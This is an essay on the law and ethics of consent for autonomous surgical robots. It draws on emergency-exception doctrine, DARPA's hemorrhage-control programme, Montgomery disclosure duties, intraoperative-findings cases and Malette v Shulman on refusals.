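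Iserson thus extends the exception to a doctor who uses a program. This is a modest step because the doctor still decides and can ignore the program. It doesn't cover the roadside machine, which no doctor is using, and some of his other remarks suggest that he would hesitate to go that far. He told Physician's Weekly that informed consent becomes useless once AI is "baked into" a system in a way that patients cannot refuse. Iserson, Baker and colleagues (2024) also worry that doctors who rely on AI will lose the skill to notice when it is wrong. In an article by Kusterbeck, he suggests, as one safeguard, having another clinician or a different AI program review the result. An unstaffed post could use only the second program, and two programs trained on similar records may well make the same mistake.

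Bignami and colleagues also describe a framework by Rose and Shapiro for deciding when a patient must consent to AI and when notifying her is enough. Its five criteria are how autonomous the system is, how far it departs from standard practice, how much it interacts with the patient, how risky it is, and how much administrative work consent would involve. Doctors need only notify patients about supportive tools, but must get full consent for autonomous systems that significantly change the standard of care. The roadside machine would need full consent, which the cyclist cannot give. For such cases Bignami and colleagues rely on necessity and proportionality, and ask clinicians to document what they did. So the framework doesn't remove the need for an exception or establish what justifies one.

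### Presumed consent

The most familiar justification is that the patient would consent if anyone could ask. *The General Consent Trap*, a blog post by samashoo, says the law treats a patient with severe trauma as consenting because a reasonable person would want their life saved. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a literature review, similarly holds that treating someone without consent in an emergency does not necessarily violate their autonomy.

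Whether people consent to an act depends on how it is described, and the same must be true of the consent that a rescuer presumes. If asked "Do you want someone to stop the bleeding?", nearly everyone in the cyclist's position would say yes. Some of them might say no if asked "Do you want this machine to open your abdomen, with nobody watching, given its record so far?" The second question is the fair one, because it describes what would actually happen to the cyclist. Ms A, the patient offered robot-assisted surgery on her arm, was entitled to care about who or what operated on her, and there is no reason to think people stop caring about this when they are unconscious.

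Researchers know little about how people would answer this question. *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* reports that members of four focus groups broadly agreed that the ordinary standards of consent should apply to AI, including for patients who lack capacity. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* also argues that AI, including robots that both decide and act, needs no new paradigm of consent. One participant in the Wales focus groups would refuse AI on someone else's behalf if it merely sped things up, but would reluctantly accept it if it could definitely do the job and there was no chance that people could.

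One remark in a focus group is weak evidence, but it is plausible that people accept a machine because no human can come. If so, a health service cannot take one survey in which, say, 90 per cent of the public would accept a robot surgeon and apply that figure everywhere. The cyclist, three hours from a surgeon, would probably accept the machine, but a patient with the same wound in a city hospital might not if a surgeon were available.

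Presumed consent is also limited to what the emergency requires. Samashoo argues that it does not cover software that records a consultation for the medical notes, since better notes do not save the patient's life. By the same reasoning, the machine may film the cyclist's abdomen to operate, but its owners need a separate justification for keeping the film to train the next model. Presumed consent also cannot excuse a machine that falls short of proper safety standards. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that even actual consent cannot excuse such a medical AI, and presumed consent can hardly justify more than actual consent does.

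Finally, presumed consent is a prediction that the patient would agree, and a correct prediction doesn't usually give anyone permission. A man who takes his neighbour's car, rightly confident that she would have lent it, should still have asked her. He has a much better excuse if she was unreachable and he needed the car to get a child to hospital. Presuming consent seems acceptable only when asking is impossible and waiting is dangerous, so the justification depends partly on necessity. John Hooker's test of implied consent avoids the problem of relying on prediction by using consistency instead.

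### Necessity

The House of Lords considered necessity in *Re F*, reported as *[1989] 2 All ER 545* (1989). The case concerned the sterilisation of a woman whose mental disability left her unable to consent. Lord Goff, one of the judges, drew on a general principle that could make treatment without consent lawful. He found it in cases where one person helps another who cannot consent, such as by dragging them out of the path of a vehicle. He held that this kind of necessity often arises in an emergency but does not require one. Doctors and nurses can also care for a patient whom a stroke has left unable to consent for years.

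Lord Goff set two conditions for relying on necessity. There must be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person being helped, and the action must be one a reasonable person would take in their best interests. Necessity does not justify what he called officious intervention, where a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or where the intervention goes against the known wishes of someone able to form them rationally. Parliament has since put the rules for incapacitated adults into the Mental Capacity Act, but his speech still helps explain why such rules make sense.

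Of the three justifications, necessity depends least on who the rescuer is. Lord Goff's example is a railway accident in which staff, passengers and outsiders rush to help, and a surgeon amputates an unconscious passenger's limb to free him from the wreckage. The surgeon needs no earlier relationship with the passenger. A stranger with no medical training can also be justified in helping, because "it is the necessity itself which provides the justification".

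The rescuer's identity still matters under the rule about a more appropriate person. A surgeon who can arrive in time is more appropriate than the machine, so the machine must wait for her. In Lord Goff's account of the rule's history, courts once let the master of a ship in distant parts act for the owner without instructions because the owner was so hard to reach, a difficulty that modern communications have overcome. In the same way, a working video link from the post to a surgeon removes the necessity for a machine to decide anything she could decide, even if only the machine can do the cutting.

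DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding a machine that raises this problem. Its *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (2025) invites teams to build a system that finds bleeding in the abdomen or pelvis and stops it for at least 48 hours without a surgeon. The 36-month programme has about $32.4 million, and teams will test their systems on large animals. DARPA estimates that 24 per cent of deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable, and that bleeding in the torso, where nobody can apply a tourniquet, contributed to 60 per cent of those. It excludes injuries that kill within 30 minutes because the system could not help in time.

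A medic will be present and can put the robot in place, change its instruments, and give blood or fluids, but DARPA tells the teams not to rely on the medic for surgical decisions. The system must locate the bleeding, decide "whether to treat" it, and choose the treatment.

Necessity supports the first two of these tasks, since the medic can't locate a torn vessel deep in the pelvis and no surgeon is near. It gives less support to the third. Whether to operate depends partly on surgical facts that the medic can't judge and partly on what the soldier wants, which the medic may have heard him say on the stretcher. The medic is present and is the more appropriate judge of the soldier's wishes. Giving the medic a veto would have few drawbacks. An army also knows whom it will be treating and could ask its soldiers before it deploys them, so it can't easily claim later that asking was impossible.

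The 48-hour limit makes DARPA's machine easier to justify. Lord Goff thought that a surgeon who operates on someone temporarily unconscious should do only what is reasonably required before the patient comes round. A machine that clamps a vessel and then hands the patient over leaves more of the later decisions to the patient than one that does the final repair.

A hospital's own decisions can create the need for a machine to operate in an emergency. Suppose a hospital dismisses its night surgeon to save money and installs a machine instead. If a patient is bleeding one night and no surgeon can reach her in time, the machine should probably operate, because she will die otherwise. But the managers still can't defend their staffing by pointing out that no surgeon was available.

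### The duty to rescue

The third justification starts from the rescuer's obligations. The philosopher Peter Singer asks whether someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning must wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Almost everyone says yes. The law often requires less. Lord Goff thought that a doctor who volunteers to help a woman who has fainted in a theatre is bound only by the Hippocratic oath. But he agreed that a doctor who has assumed responsibility for a patient can have a legal duty to treat them.

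A duty is better assigned to a machine's owners than to the machine, which cannot understand an obligation or be at fault for neglecting one. If a health service puts up a roadside post and advertises it, cyclists may rely on the post and ride further from town. The service has then assumed some responsibility for them, and it would need a good reason to program the machine to ignore everyone who arrives unconscious.

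But a duty to rescue does not by itself make it permissible to operate. A doctor's duty to save a patient with failing kidneys doesn't entitle her to take a kidney from the man in the next bed, and a duty to save the cyclist doesn't entitle anyone to override his refusal. The health service must first show, through presumed consent or necessity, that operating is permissible. Only then does the duty to rescue make it obligatory. Even then, the duty is to save him by whatever acceptable means will work. If a helicopter and a surgeon would save more people for the same money, the duty is a reason to choose them over the machine.

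Todd Taylor, an emergency physician, argues for machines in a comment under ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence in the ED* (2024), the article in which Iserson and colleagues set out their worries. He writes that about 4.5 billion people lack the healthcare those worries concern. He says AI may become their only source of care, perhaps through kiosks that diagnose and treat without a human practitioner, and he thinks withholding it from them is unwarranted. He accepts that some people will suffer from wrong diagnoses, as they do now.

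Taylor is right that the fair comparison for these patients is often with no care at all, rather than with an excellent hospital. The weakness in this argument is that a government can change what care is available. A government that can afford a surgical robot for every district might be able to train people to do emergency operations instead, and its citizens could reasonably ask why it didn't.

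### Objections to a machine as rescuer

John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, doubts that a machine could take over the surgeon's moral role. In *Ethical trust in the context of robot assisted surgery*, he writes that a robot cannot care whether the patient lives or dies, and that only its human operators bear this burden. He also holds that altering someone's body requires a very high standard of personal responsibility. A critic of the roadside machine can build on this by arguing that the unconscious cyclist has a claim against anyone who would cut him open, and that whoever does so should recognise the claim and judge that his need outweighs it. On this view, a machine does not recognise the cyclist's claim by registering his falling blood pressure.

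Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues argue in *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?* (2023) that a robot's lack of feeling is an advantage. Good surgeons set their emotions aside in the operating theatre, they reason, so the best surgeon is the one who works most like an intelligent machine. They conclude that a robot doing a colleague's work is in effect a physician while it does so. The point about emotion is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A surgeon who is detached while she cuts has already decided that this patient should have the operation, and will have to answer for it afterwards. Patuzzo and colleagues describe a human doctor who decides whether to use the robot and when to stop it, but there is no such doctor at the roadside.

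A better reply to Sullins is that a rescuer need not recognise the patient's claims at the moment of rescue. A public defibrillator does not recognise anyone's claims, and hardly anyone thinks it wrongs the man it revives. The people who installed it considered the claims of people like him beforehand. This reply has limits, since a bystander still has to attach the pads, and abdominal surgery is far more intrusive than a shock. Sullins concedes that where the choice is between remote surgery and nothing, as on a battlefield, he would give up the niceties of human care to save a life. In his example, though, a surgeon is operating from a distance and still bears the burden.

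Others argue that people are owed a human decision when their lives are at stake. The argument is best known from the debate over autonomous weapons, where Peter Asaro and others hold that only a human may decide to kill someone, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. In medicine, people usually make the milder claim that clinicians should have the last word. Bignami and colleagues find versions of it in the World Health Organization's guidance, in the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk medical systems, and in work by Gauss and colleagues, who would restrict AI in trauma care to supporting decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, Chenais, Lagarde and Gil-Jardiné (2023) hold that when a patient cannot consent, responsibility for an AI-assisted decision shifts to the health professionals. They also ask whether professionals should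 use AI at all in that situation.

The argument from weapons does not apply well to the cyclist, because he will die if nobody operates, while a soldier's target will live if nobody fires. It applies better when a system decides against treatment, as any system that makes treatment decisions sometimes will. A wounded soldier has grounds for complaint if a program classes him as beyond help without a person looking at him first.

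When no human can be reached, requiring a human decision means that no one decides about the cyclist's treatment. Supporters of the machine can add that humans did decide, when they specified the circumstances in which it should operate. Critics answer that those people decided only about a category of patients, and that the cyclist is owed a decision about his own case from someone who could notice if it was unusual. They seem to be right that he loses something, but it is much harder to believe that he would rather die than lose it. The critics' argument is stronger when a human could have decided and the designers left that person out, as with DARPA's medic.

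A third objection is that the exception presupposes professional judgement. Lord Goff required doctors to act in line with a responsible and competent body of professional opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, also gives clinicians the job of finding the lawful authority for treatment and considering the patient's known wishes. That job can involve a lot of improvising. For example, a lorry driver who has pulled over may have spoken to the cyclist before the cyclist passed out, and a surgeon would ask the driver about it.

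Lord Goff also let untrained strangers help, but a reasonable stranger attempts only what a stranger can do competently. He might pull a man from a wreck or press on a wound, but he wouldn't cut open an abdomen. The fair test for a surgical machine is whether responsible surgeons would approve of its attempting the operation when no such surgeon could reach the patient. They have no basis for approving it today, since no machine has done such an operation alone, even in an animal. This objection looks decisive for now, but trials could answer it.

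### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that trials have produced a competent machine, and its builders must decide when it should operate on an unconscious stranger. The following is illustrative arithmetic with invented numbers. The machine acts if

p × g > (1 − p) × w

Here p is the chance that the patient would accept the operation, g is how much the operation raises the chance of survival compared with waiting for a human, and w is the wrong of treating someone who would have refused, measured in lives. If w is 2, treating one such person is as bad as two deaths.

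For a patient like the cyclist, let p = 0.97 and g = 0.35. The left side is 0.3395 and the right side is 0.03 × w, so the inequality favours acting unless w exceeds about 11.3. Of a thousand such patients, 970 would accept the operation, and the machine saves the lives of about 340 of them. The other 30 get an operation they would have refused. If builders leave the machine idle, they are in effect letting about eleven willing patients die for each unwilling patient they spare.

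If the patient is instead bleeding slowly and a surgeon is a few minutes away, the machine adds little, so g = 0.02. Fewer people would accept it merely to save time (the participant in Wales would not), so p = 0.80. By the inequality, acting is now better only if w is below 0.08. Per thousand patients, the machine saves 16 willing people and operates on 200 unwilling ones. Anyone who thinks an unwanted operation is even a tenth as bad as a death should want the machine to wait.

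The limit on w depends heavily on p. With g still at 0.35, the limit is about 35 if p is 0.99 and about 3 if p is 0.90. Nobody has measured p for an operation by an unattended machine.

Machine error lowers g. Some patients who look as if they are bleeding internally are not, and opening them up can only harm them. Let q be the share of the machine's patients who really are bleeding, and suppose that the operation raises their chance of survival by 0.40 and lowers everyone else's by 0.10. Then g = 0.40q − 0.10(1 − q). With p fixed at 0.97, the results are:

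| Share really bleeding (q) | Gain in survival (g) | Acting is favoured unless w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 | 11.3 |
| 64% | 0.22 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

The top row is close to what human triage has achieved, since DARPA reports that over 10 per cent of the casualties evacuated for suspected torso bleeding of this kind turned out not to have it. The second row shows that even a good detector can raise many false alarms. Bignami and colleagues describe a program by Levy and colleagues that detected free fluid in the abdomen on ultrasound with 94 per cent accuracy. Suppose a machine correctly classified 94 per cent of bleeding patients and 94 per cent of the rest, and one arrival in ten was bleeding. Out of a thousand arrivals, it would flag 94 who were bleeding and 54 who were not, so only about 64 per cent of its alarms would be right. Surgical mistakes would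 also lower the limit on w. If clumsy clipping cut the benefit to bleeding patients from 0.40 to 0.30, g in the top row would fall to 0.26 and the limit to about 8.4.

Some critics would reject the calculation whatever the numbers, because they deny that violating a right can be weighed against benefits. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called rights side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results. On this view, the survival of 340 people cannot make it permissible to cut open the 30 who would have refused, since the 30 are wronged for a benefit that goes entirely to the survivors.

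Taken literally, this would stop human surgeons as well. No surgeon can be certain that an unconscious stranger would agree to an operation, so she could never operate if no number of lives could outweigh the risk of wronging him. Critics therefore need to say when treating a stranger violates his right. Plausibly, it does so only if the rescuer knew of a refusal or failed to look for one as well as time allowed. A patient whose refusal nobody could have discovered is unlucky, but the rescuer has not wronged him. This defence would not cover a machine that never checks for a bracelet or wallet card refusing treatment, however well it operates.

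The inequality also gives builders a strong reason to make the machine look for refusal cards. Suppose that 3 per cent of patients would refuse, and that two thirds of them carry a card. If the machine finds the cards and leaves those patients alone, one unwilling patient remains for every 97 willing ones, and the limit on w rises from 11.3 to about 34. Without the search, the limit would reach only about 32 even if g were at its maximum of 1, which would require flawless surgery on patients who would all otherwise have died.

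## Consent to a robot's operation, and changes of plan during it

Most surgical patients, unlike the cyclist, are awake beforehand and can say what they want. Suppose Ruth signs a consent form to have her gallbladder removed, but nobody tells her that a highly autonomous robot (level 4) will do the clipping and cutting while a surgeon supervises. The operation goes well, but it is doubtful that she consented to a robot performing it.

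The closest legal precedents concern patients who got a different surgeon from the one they expected. In *Perna v Pirozzi* (1983), a man had agreed to have his urologist remove his kidney stones, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated instead. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a surgeon who operates without the patient's permission commits a battery, even if the patient had agreed to the same operation by someone else. English hospitals try to avoid this problem with the health department's model consent form, on which patients accept that nobody can guarantee which person will operate, as long as that person has appropriate experience. A patient who signs has agreed to a substitute surgeon, but the form would be hard to apply to a robot because it refers to a person with appropriate experience.

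Consent to a procedure does not automatically include consent to a machine performing it. English judges might still not call Ruth's operation a battery, because they generally treat consent as real if the patient understood the broad nature of the procedure. They treat a failure to inform the patient as negligence, so Ruth's claim would then depend on what her surgeon should have told her.

### The disclosure standard in Montgomery

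The standard comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in October 1999. Women with diabetes are more likely to have large babies, and the court put their risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis, at 9 to 10 per cent. Montgomery's doctor did not routinely mention this risk because she thought a grave outcome for the baby very unlikely and expected that women who knew of the risk would choose a caesarean. The delivery went wrong, and Montgomery's son has serious disabilities.

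The seven justices in *Montgomery* held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The justices refused to reduce materiality to a percentage. PNBA's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a summary by an association of negligence barristers, points out that judges, rather than medical experts, decide whether a doctor should have discussed an option.

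A surgeon who believes the robot is safer, but keeps quiet about it because Ruth might say no, is in much the same position as Montgomery's doctor. She may well be right about the robot, but under *Montgomery* she still has to tell Ruth and let her choose.

According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, there were no known reported civil cases on robot surgery in its jurisdiction, but *Montgomery* probably requires a surgeon who plans to use a robot to explain the conventional alternatives, the advantages of each approach, and her training. It probably also requires her to say whether another qualified surgeon or someone from the manufacturer will be there, and what will happen if the team has to switch to conventional surgery. She should disclose her training because of cases like that of Stephen Pettitt, who died after robot-assisted heart surgery in 2015, the first operation of its kind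 in the UK. His surgeon had practised on a simulator and watched four relevant robotic operations, but had no one-to-one training. The coroner found no guidelines on training for the procedure or on what to tell patients.

That list is for robots that a surgeon steers. Ruth would also need to know which steps the robot carries out by itself, who can stop it, and how often it goes wrong. How often a new machine goes wrong is hard to estimate. By a standard rule of thumb, if a robot has done n operations without an injury, its true injury rate could still be up to about 3/n. If it has removed 60 gallbladders without injuring a bile duct, the rate could be as high as 5 per cent, while human surgeons injure the main bile duct in well under 1 per cent of these operations. Telling Ruth only that there have been "no injuries so far" would therefore mislead her badly. The makers would need about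 600 operations without an injury to show that the rate is below 0.5 per cent. An honest surgeon would give her the robot's count and the human rate, and admit that nobody knows the robot's rate yet. If old infections have scarred the tissue around Ruth's gallbladder, she should also hear whether anyone has tested the robot on scarred tissue.

### What patients want to know

Whether a reasonable patient would care about these details is partly an empirical question. For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 adults who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Given a list of 18 kinds of information, 49 said they would need to know how the robot would be used, 44 said the same of the risk of unexpected complications, and 43 of the surgical team's experience with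 robots. Thirty-seven wanted to hear about alternatives, and 35 wanted to know how many times the robot had done the operation. Participants compared telling patients about the robot to telling them that a trainee will take part. All the participants expected the surgeon to be in the room.

Fifty-six per cent of respondents were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. This fell to 43 per cent (46 in the abstract) if the robot controlled the instruments, and to 14 per cent if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

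These figures are rough. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part, all were patients of one hospital, and none was facing the surgery. With 50 people, a result of 56 per cent is compatible with anything from about 42 to 70 per cent in the population they came from, so it is uncertain whether most patients would be willing. The interviewers also described the robots' benefits at the start and deliberately avoided the term "AI", which may have made people more willing. Ticking an item on a list takes little effort, so the long list of wants doesn't prove that each item would change a decision. The gap between 43 and 14 per cent is more convincing, since the same people answered both questions.

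Many clinicians think such disclosure goes too far. Two American bodies, the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, advise hospitals to notify patients when AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) calls this advice a surprisingly hard line, since doctors do not ask patients to approve one scalpel over another. A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, asked whether surgeons should also get permission for each type of suture. A few of Wu and colleagues' participants saw the robot as just another tool.

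The comparison with a scalpel is fair for a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements, but Ruth's robot influences where the surgeon cuts, which a scalpel does not. The trainee is a better comparison, because there too the patient has a different operator with a different record. Disclosure does not let patients dictate technique either. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a legal and ethical review, holds that doctors should respect a refusal of AI when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Ruth could therefore turn down the robot, but she could not insist on a method that her surgeon considers unsafe.

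### Full consent or notification

Hospitals use so many programs that discussing each one separately would overwhelm patients. Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of automatic electrocardiogram readers, which affect treatment but which doctors rarely mention. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some patients wanted to be told about AI in surgery but did not mind if no one told them about AI in appointment scheduling.

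*An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices* (Rose and Shapiro, 2024) separates systems that require formal consent, those that require notification and those that require neither. Bignami and colleagues apply this framework to trauma care. The table applies its five criteria to two systems. One is software that recognises structures such as major blood vessels and creates "no-fly zones" around them. Counsel described it as still in trials. The other is a miniature robot that İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026) propose in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* for work inside the womb. It would enter through the cervix, then either remove a polyp or block the fallopian tubes with implants to sterilise the patient.

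| Criterion | No-fly-zone software | Womb robot |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the system | Keeps instruments out of certain areas; the surgeon makes every cut | Plans its route, finds the target and does the task; a doctor approves irreversible steps |
| Departure from standard practice | Small, since the surgeon does the usual operation | Large, since nobody has built even a prototype |
| Patient interaction | None | Works inside the patient's body but does not converse with her |
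| Clinical risk | Modest: it may miss a vessel or block a movement the surgeon needs | High: it could pierce the womb, or sterilise someone by mistake |
| Administrative burden | Heavy, if every background function needs a signature | Light, since she has to sign a consent form anyway |
| Result | Notification | Formal consent |

If the surgeon can override the no-fly zones, notifying patients about them seems enough. If she can't, and a vessel starts to bleed inside a zone, the software is controlling part of the operation, and patients should have the chance to agree to that.

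Patient interaction is a poor criterion for judging surgical machines. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, adapted the framework to score 114 trials. They dropped administrative burden and scored the other four criteria from 1 to 3. For patient interaction, they gave the top mark to highly interactive, personalised interfaces, so a chatbot would outscore a robot that cuts open an unconscious patient. Adding up such scores can also hide high autonomy and clinical risk. A machine with 3 for each of these and 1 for each of the other two criteria totals 8, the same as a machine with 2 for everything.

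Rose herself seems to give autonomy more weight than this. She told Kusterbeck that once a tool makes decisions separately from humans, patients should take part in a consent process beforehand. That is the better reading of the framework for invasive procedures, so a robot that decides where to cut requires the patient's formal consent, even if its other scores are low.

Some legislators have set simpler rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and an Italian law of 2025 requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. The Italian rule would cover Ruth's robot. It is less clear whether the EU rule would, because an anaesthetised patient may not count as interacting directly with the robot.

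### Consent to a machine that nobody can explain

A surgeon may be unable to explain why a robot's program chooses one movement over another. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* considers the objection that if a clinician cannot even minimally reconstruct or communicate the reasoning behind an AI recommendation, the patient lacks information needed for meaningful consent. It answers that forcing a model to be more interpretable can make it less accurate, and that reliability in a given context is a better measure than interpretability.

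This answer is mostly right. Patients consent to general anaesthesia although scientists do not fully understand how the drugs produce unconsciousness. To decide, patients need to know what will happen to them, how likely it is to go wrong and what the alternatives are. A surgeon can explain all of this about an opaque machine if somebody has measured how reliable it is. Nobody has done so for a new robot, so the appeal to reliability is weakest where patients most need it. Ruth can still consent to such a robot, as Ms A could to her robot-assisted arm surgery, provided she knows that its reliability is unknown.

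Reliability figures can also hide a choice between harms. When a robot removes tumours close to the nerves controlling the bladder, for example, cutting wide lowers the risk that the cancer returns but raises the risk of incontinence. Two patients who see the same overall success rate could reasonably want different margins. A robot's opacity is a serious obstacle to consent when it hides a trade-off like this, which is the patient's to make. Patients need to know which risk the program gives priority to reducing, and if its makers can't tell them, the surgeon and patient should choose the margin beforehand and make the robot keep to it.

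Many current consent forms leave out much simpler information. Su and colleagues studied forms from 114 trials, few of them high-risk, and found that 58 per cent did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for, and 18 per cent mentioned no risks. Only 14 per cent were both short and reasonably easy to read. Su and colleagues saw only the forms in a public registry, so the versions patients signed may have been better.

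### Unexpected findings under anaesthetic

Even after a good conversation with the patient, a surgeon may find something during the operation that they did not discuss. The classic case is *Mohr v Williams* (1905). Anna Mohr agreed to let Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in Minnesota, operate on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, he examined her left ear thoroughly and found it in worse condition, with diseased bone. He told her family doctor, who was there at her request and did not object. Williams then operated on the left ear instead of the right. Mohr sued, claiming that he had damaged her hearing.

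The Supreme Court of Minnesota held that skill and good intentions were no defence, because a patient's consent authorises the surgeon to do only what she agreed to. The surgeon may go further only if he discovers an unexpected condition during the agreed operation and leaving it would endanger the patient's life or health. The court did not think Mohr's ear was such an emergency.

Later courts had to decide how urgent a problem must be for a surgeon to treat it without consent. In *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a court in Nova Scotia sided with a surgeon who removed a diseased testicle while repairing a hernia, because he had reasonably judged that it threatened the patient's health and that postponing its removal would be unreasonable. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a court in British Columbia ruled against a surgeon who found fibroids during a caesarean and tied the woman's fallopian tubes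 to spare her a dangerous future pregnancy. Doing it then was more convenient, but she was not about to become pregnant, so he could have waited and asked her.

Some American courts have given surgeons more latitude. In *Kennedy v Parrott* (1956), the Supreme Court of North Carolina ruled that a surgeon removing an appendix could also puncture some ovarian cysts, because general consent to an internal operation covers what sound surgical judgement requires in the area of the incision. This rule relies too heavily on the surgeon's judgement to suit a machine. Urgency is a better test because a builder can specify at least some findings, such as heavy bleeding, that clearly meet it.

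### Proposals for levels 4 and 5

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, imagine a level 4 robot that misses a malignant growth next to the surgical target while the surgeon is not watching. Six months later the patient, who was never told about the robot, returns with weight loss, pain and bleeding, and the growth is much larger. In a second version, the robot detects the growth but has no clear basis for choosing whether to cut it out, flag it to the surgeon or ignore it. Jones and Bramstedt want developers to build robots that can report uncertainty to the surgeon, who must always be able to override or stop the machine. They would keep robots from reaching level 5 for now.

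Reporting uncertainty helps only when the program detects a problem. In the original story, the robot would have reported nothing because it had not detected the growth, though a surgeon who was watching might have noticed it. So Ruth should also hear whether the robot looks for anything beyond its target, because a human surgeon usually does and patients probably assume that someone will.

İnam and colleagues designed the womb robot to stop for any unexpected anatomy or safety concern, and a doctor would then take over or switch to conventional surgery. They showed the design to ten experts, including gynaecologists, nurses and engineers, in interviews that averaged about 20 minutes. The experts thought the robot could make procedures more precise and consistent, and often insisted on continuous supervision by a doctor. One gynaecologist said it should never make critical clinical decisions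 without a doctor's approval.

This is weak support for the design. The experts saw drawings and a description that already included a supervising doctor, so their agreement may partly reflect what they were told. İnam and colleagues took notes instead of recording the interviews, and interviewed no patients. They also describe their sample inconsistently, with two anaesthesiologists in the text and none in the table of participants. More importantly, a doctor's approval is not the patient's consent. The same robot can remove a polyp and place sterilising implants, so a doctor could approve the implants for a woman who had agreed only to the polyp's removal. The surgeon in *Murray v McMurchy* sterilised a patient who had agreed only to a caesarean.

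At level 5 there is no surgeon to alert, and stopping could leave the patient with an open abdomen. If the rule for human surgeons applied, the robot would have to finish the agreed operation or end it safely, record what it found for a doctor to discuss with the patient, and treat the new problem only if waiting would seriously endanger her.

### Three options for Ruth

Midway through Ruth's operation, the robot detects a growth about two centimetres wide on her small bowel. Removing it would mean cutting out a piece of bowel and joining the ends, and the join might leak. Suppose the growth isn't bleeding or blocking anything, and a few weeks' delay would make little difference.

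The team could finish removing the gallbladder, which Ruth agreed to, take pictures of the growth, and then wake her and ask. Removing the growth would then require a second operation. If that operation carries a 1 per cent risk of a serious complication, about one in a hundred patients who have it will suffer one that immediate removal might have avoided. But all the patients who are woken get to choose, and some will want a scan or a specialist's opinion first, or no second operation.

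The robot could instead alert the supervising surgeon. She can usefully check that the growth is real and that it can wait, but she has no more authority than the robot to remove it without consent. Williams consulted a second doctor before he operated on Mohr's left ear, but this did not excuse the lack of consent. The surgeon also needs enough skill to challenge the robot's plan. Hodson, in *Machine Learning and Medical Education*, warns that if robots do most of the operating, trainee surgeons will get too little practice to do this or to handle an emergency. Wu and colleagues' participants had the same worry.

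Proceeding is justified if Ruth agreed to it in advance. The English model form already limits additional procedures to those needed to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm to her health, and has a space to list procedures she does not want without further discussion. If a robot is operating, the surgeon should also ask the patient who may carry out an additional procedure. Since so few of Wu and colleagues' participants would let a robot control decisions that could disable them, a blanket clause about "any further treatment required" should not count as permission for a robot to make such decisions.

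If Ruth has said nothing about such growths, the surgeon should confirm that this one can wait, and the team should wake her. If the robot detects a torn artery instead, it should clamp the artery at once, if it can do so competently, while alerting the surgeon. If Ruth had agreed beforehand to let her surgeon remove a suspicious growth, but not to let anyone give her a stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste) without waking her, the surgeon could remove it as long as she could rejoin the bowel. Somebody would also have to enter Ruth's limits into the robot's program before the operation.

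## When the patient refuses

If Ruth had told her surgeon that nobody was to remove any part of her bowel, the surgeon would have to leave the growth alone, even if the growth was likely to kill her. A capable adult's refusal can bind doctors even if she later loses consciousness and their only evidence of the refusal is a card.

### Malette v Shulman

On 30 June 1979 a car carrying Georgette Malette, aged 57, hit a truck head-on in Ontario. Her husband, who was driving, died. An ambulance took her unconscious to the hospital in Kirkland Lake, where David Shulman, a family doctor working a shift in the emergency department, gave her fluids for severe blood loss. A nurse then found a card in her purse. Malette had signed the card, which was in French, but it was undated and unwitnessed. It identified her as a Jehovah's Witness who wanted no blood under any circumstances, fully realised what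 that implied, and had no objection to substitutes such as Ringer's lactate, a salt solution.

Shulman knew what was on the card. When Malette's blood pressure dropped sharply, he gave her blood anyway. Her daughter arrived about three hours later, told him that her mother would not want the blood and signed a document forbidding it, but he kept giving it. He doubted that the card expressed Malette's current wishes. She might have left the faith, signed under pressure from her family, or not understood the risks, and she might have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die.

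Malette recovered well and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and might well have saved her life, but ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery.

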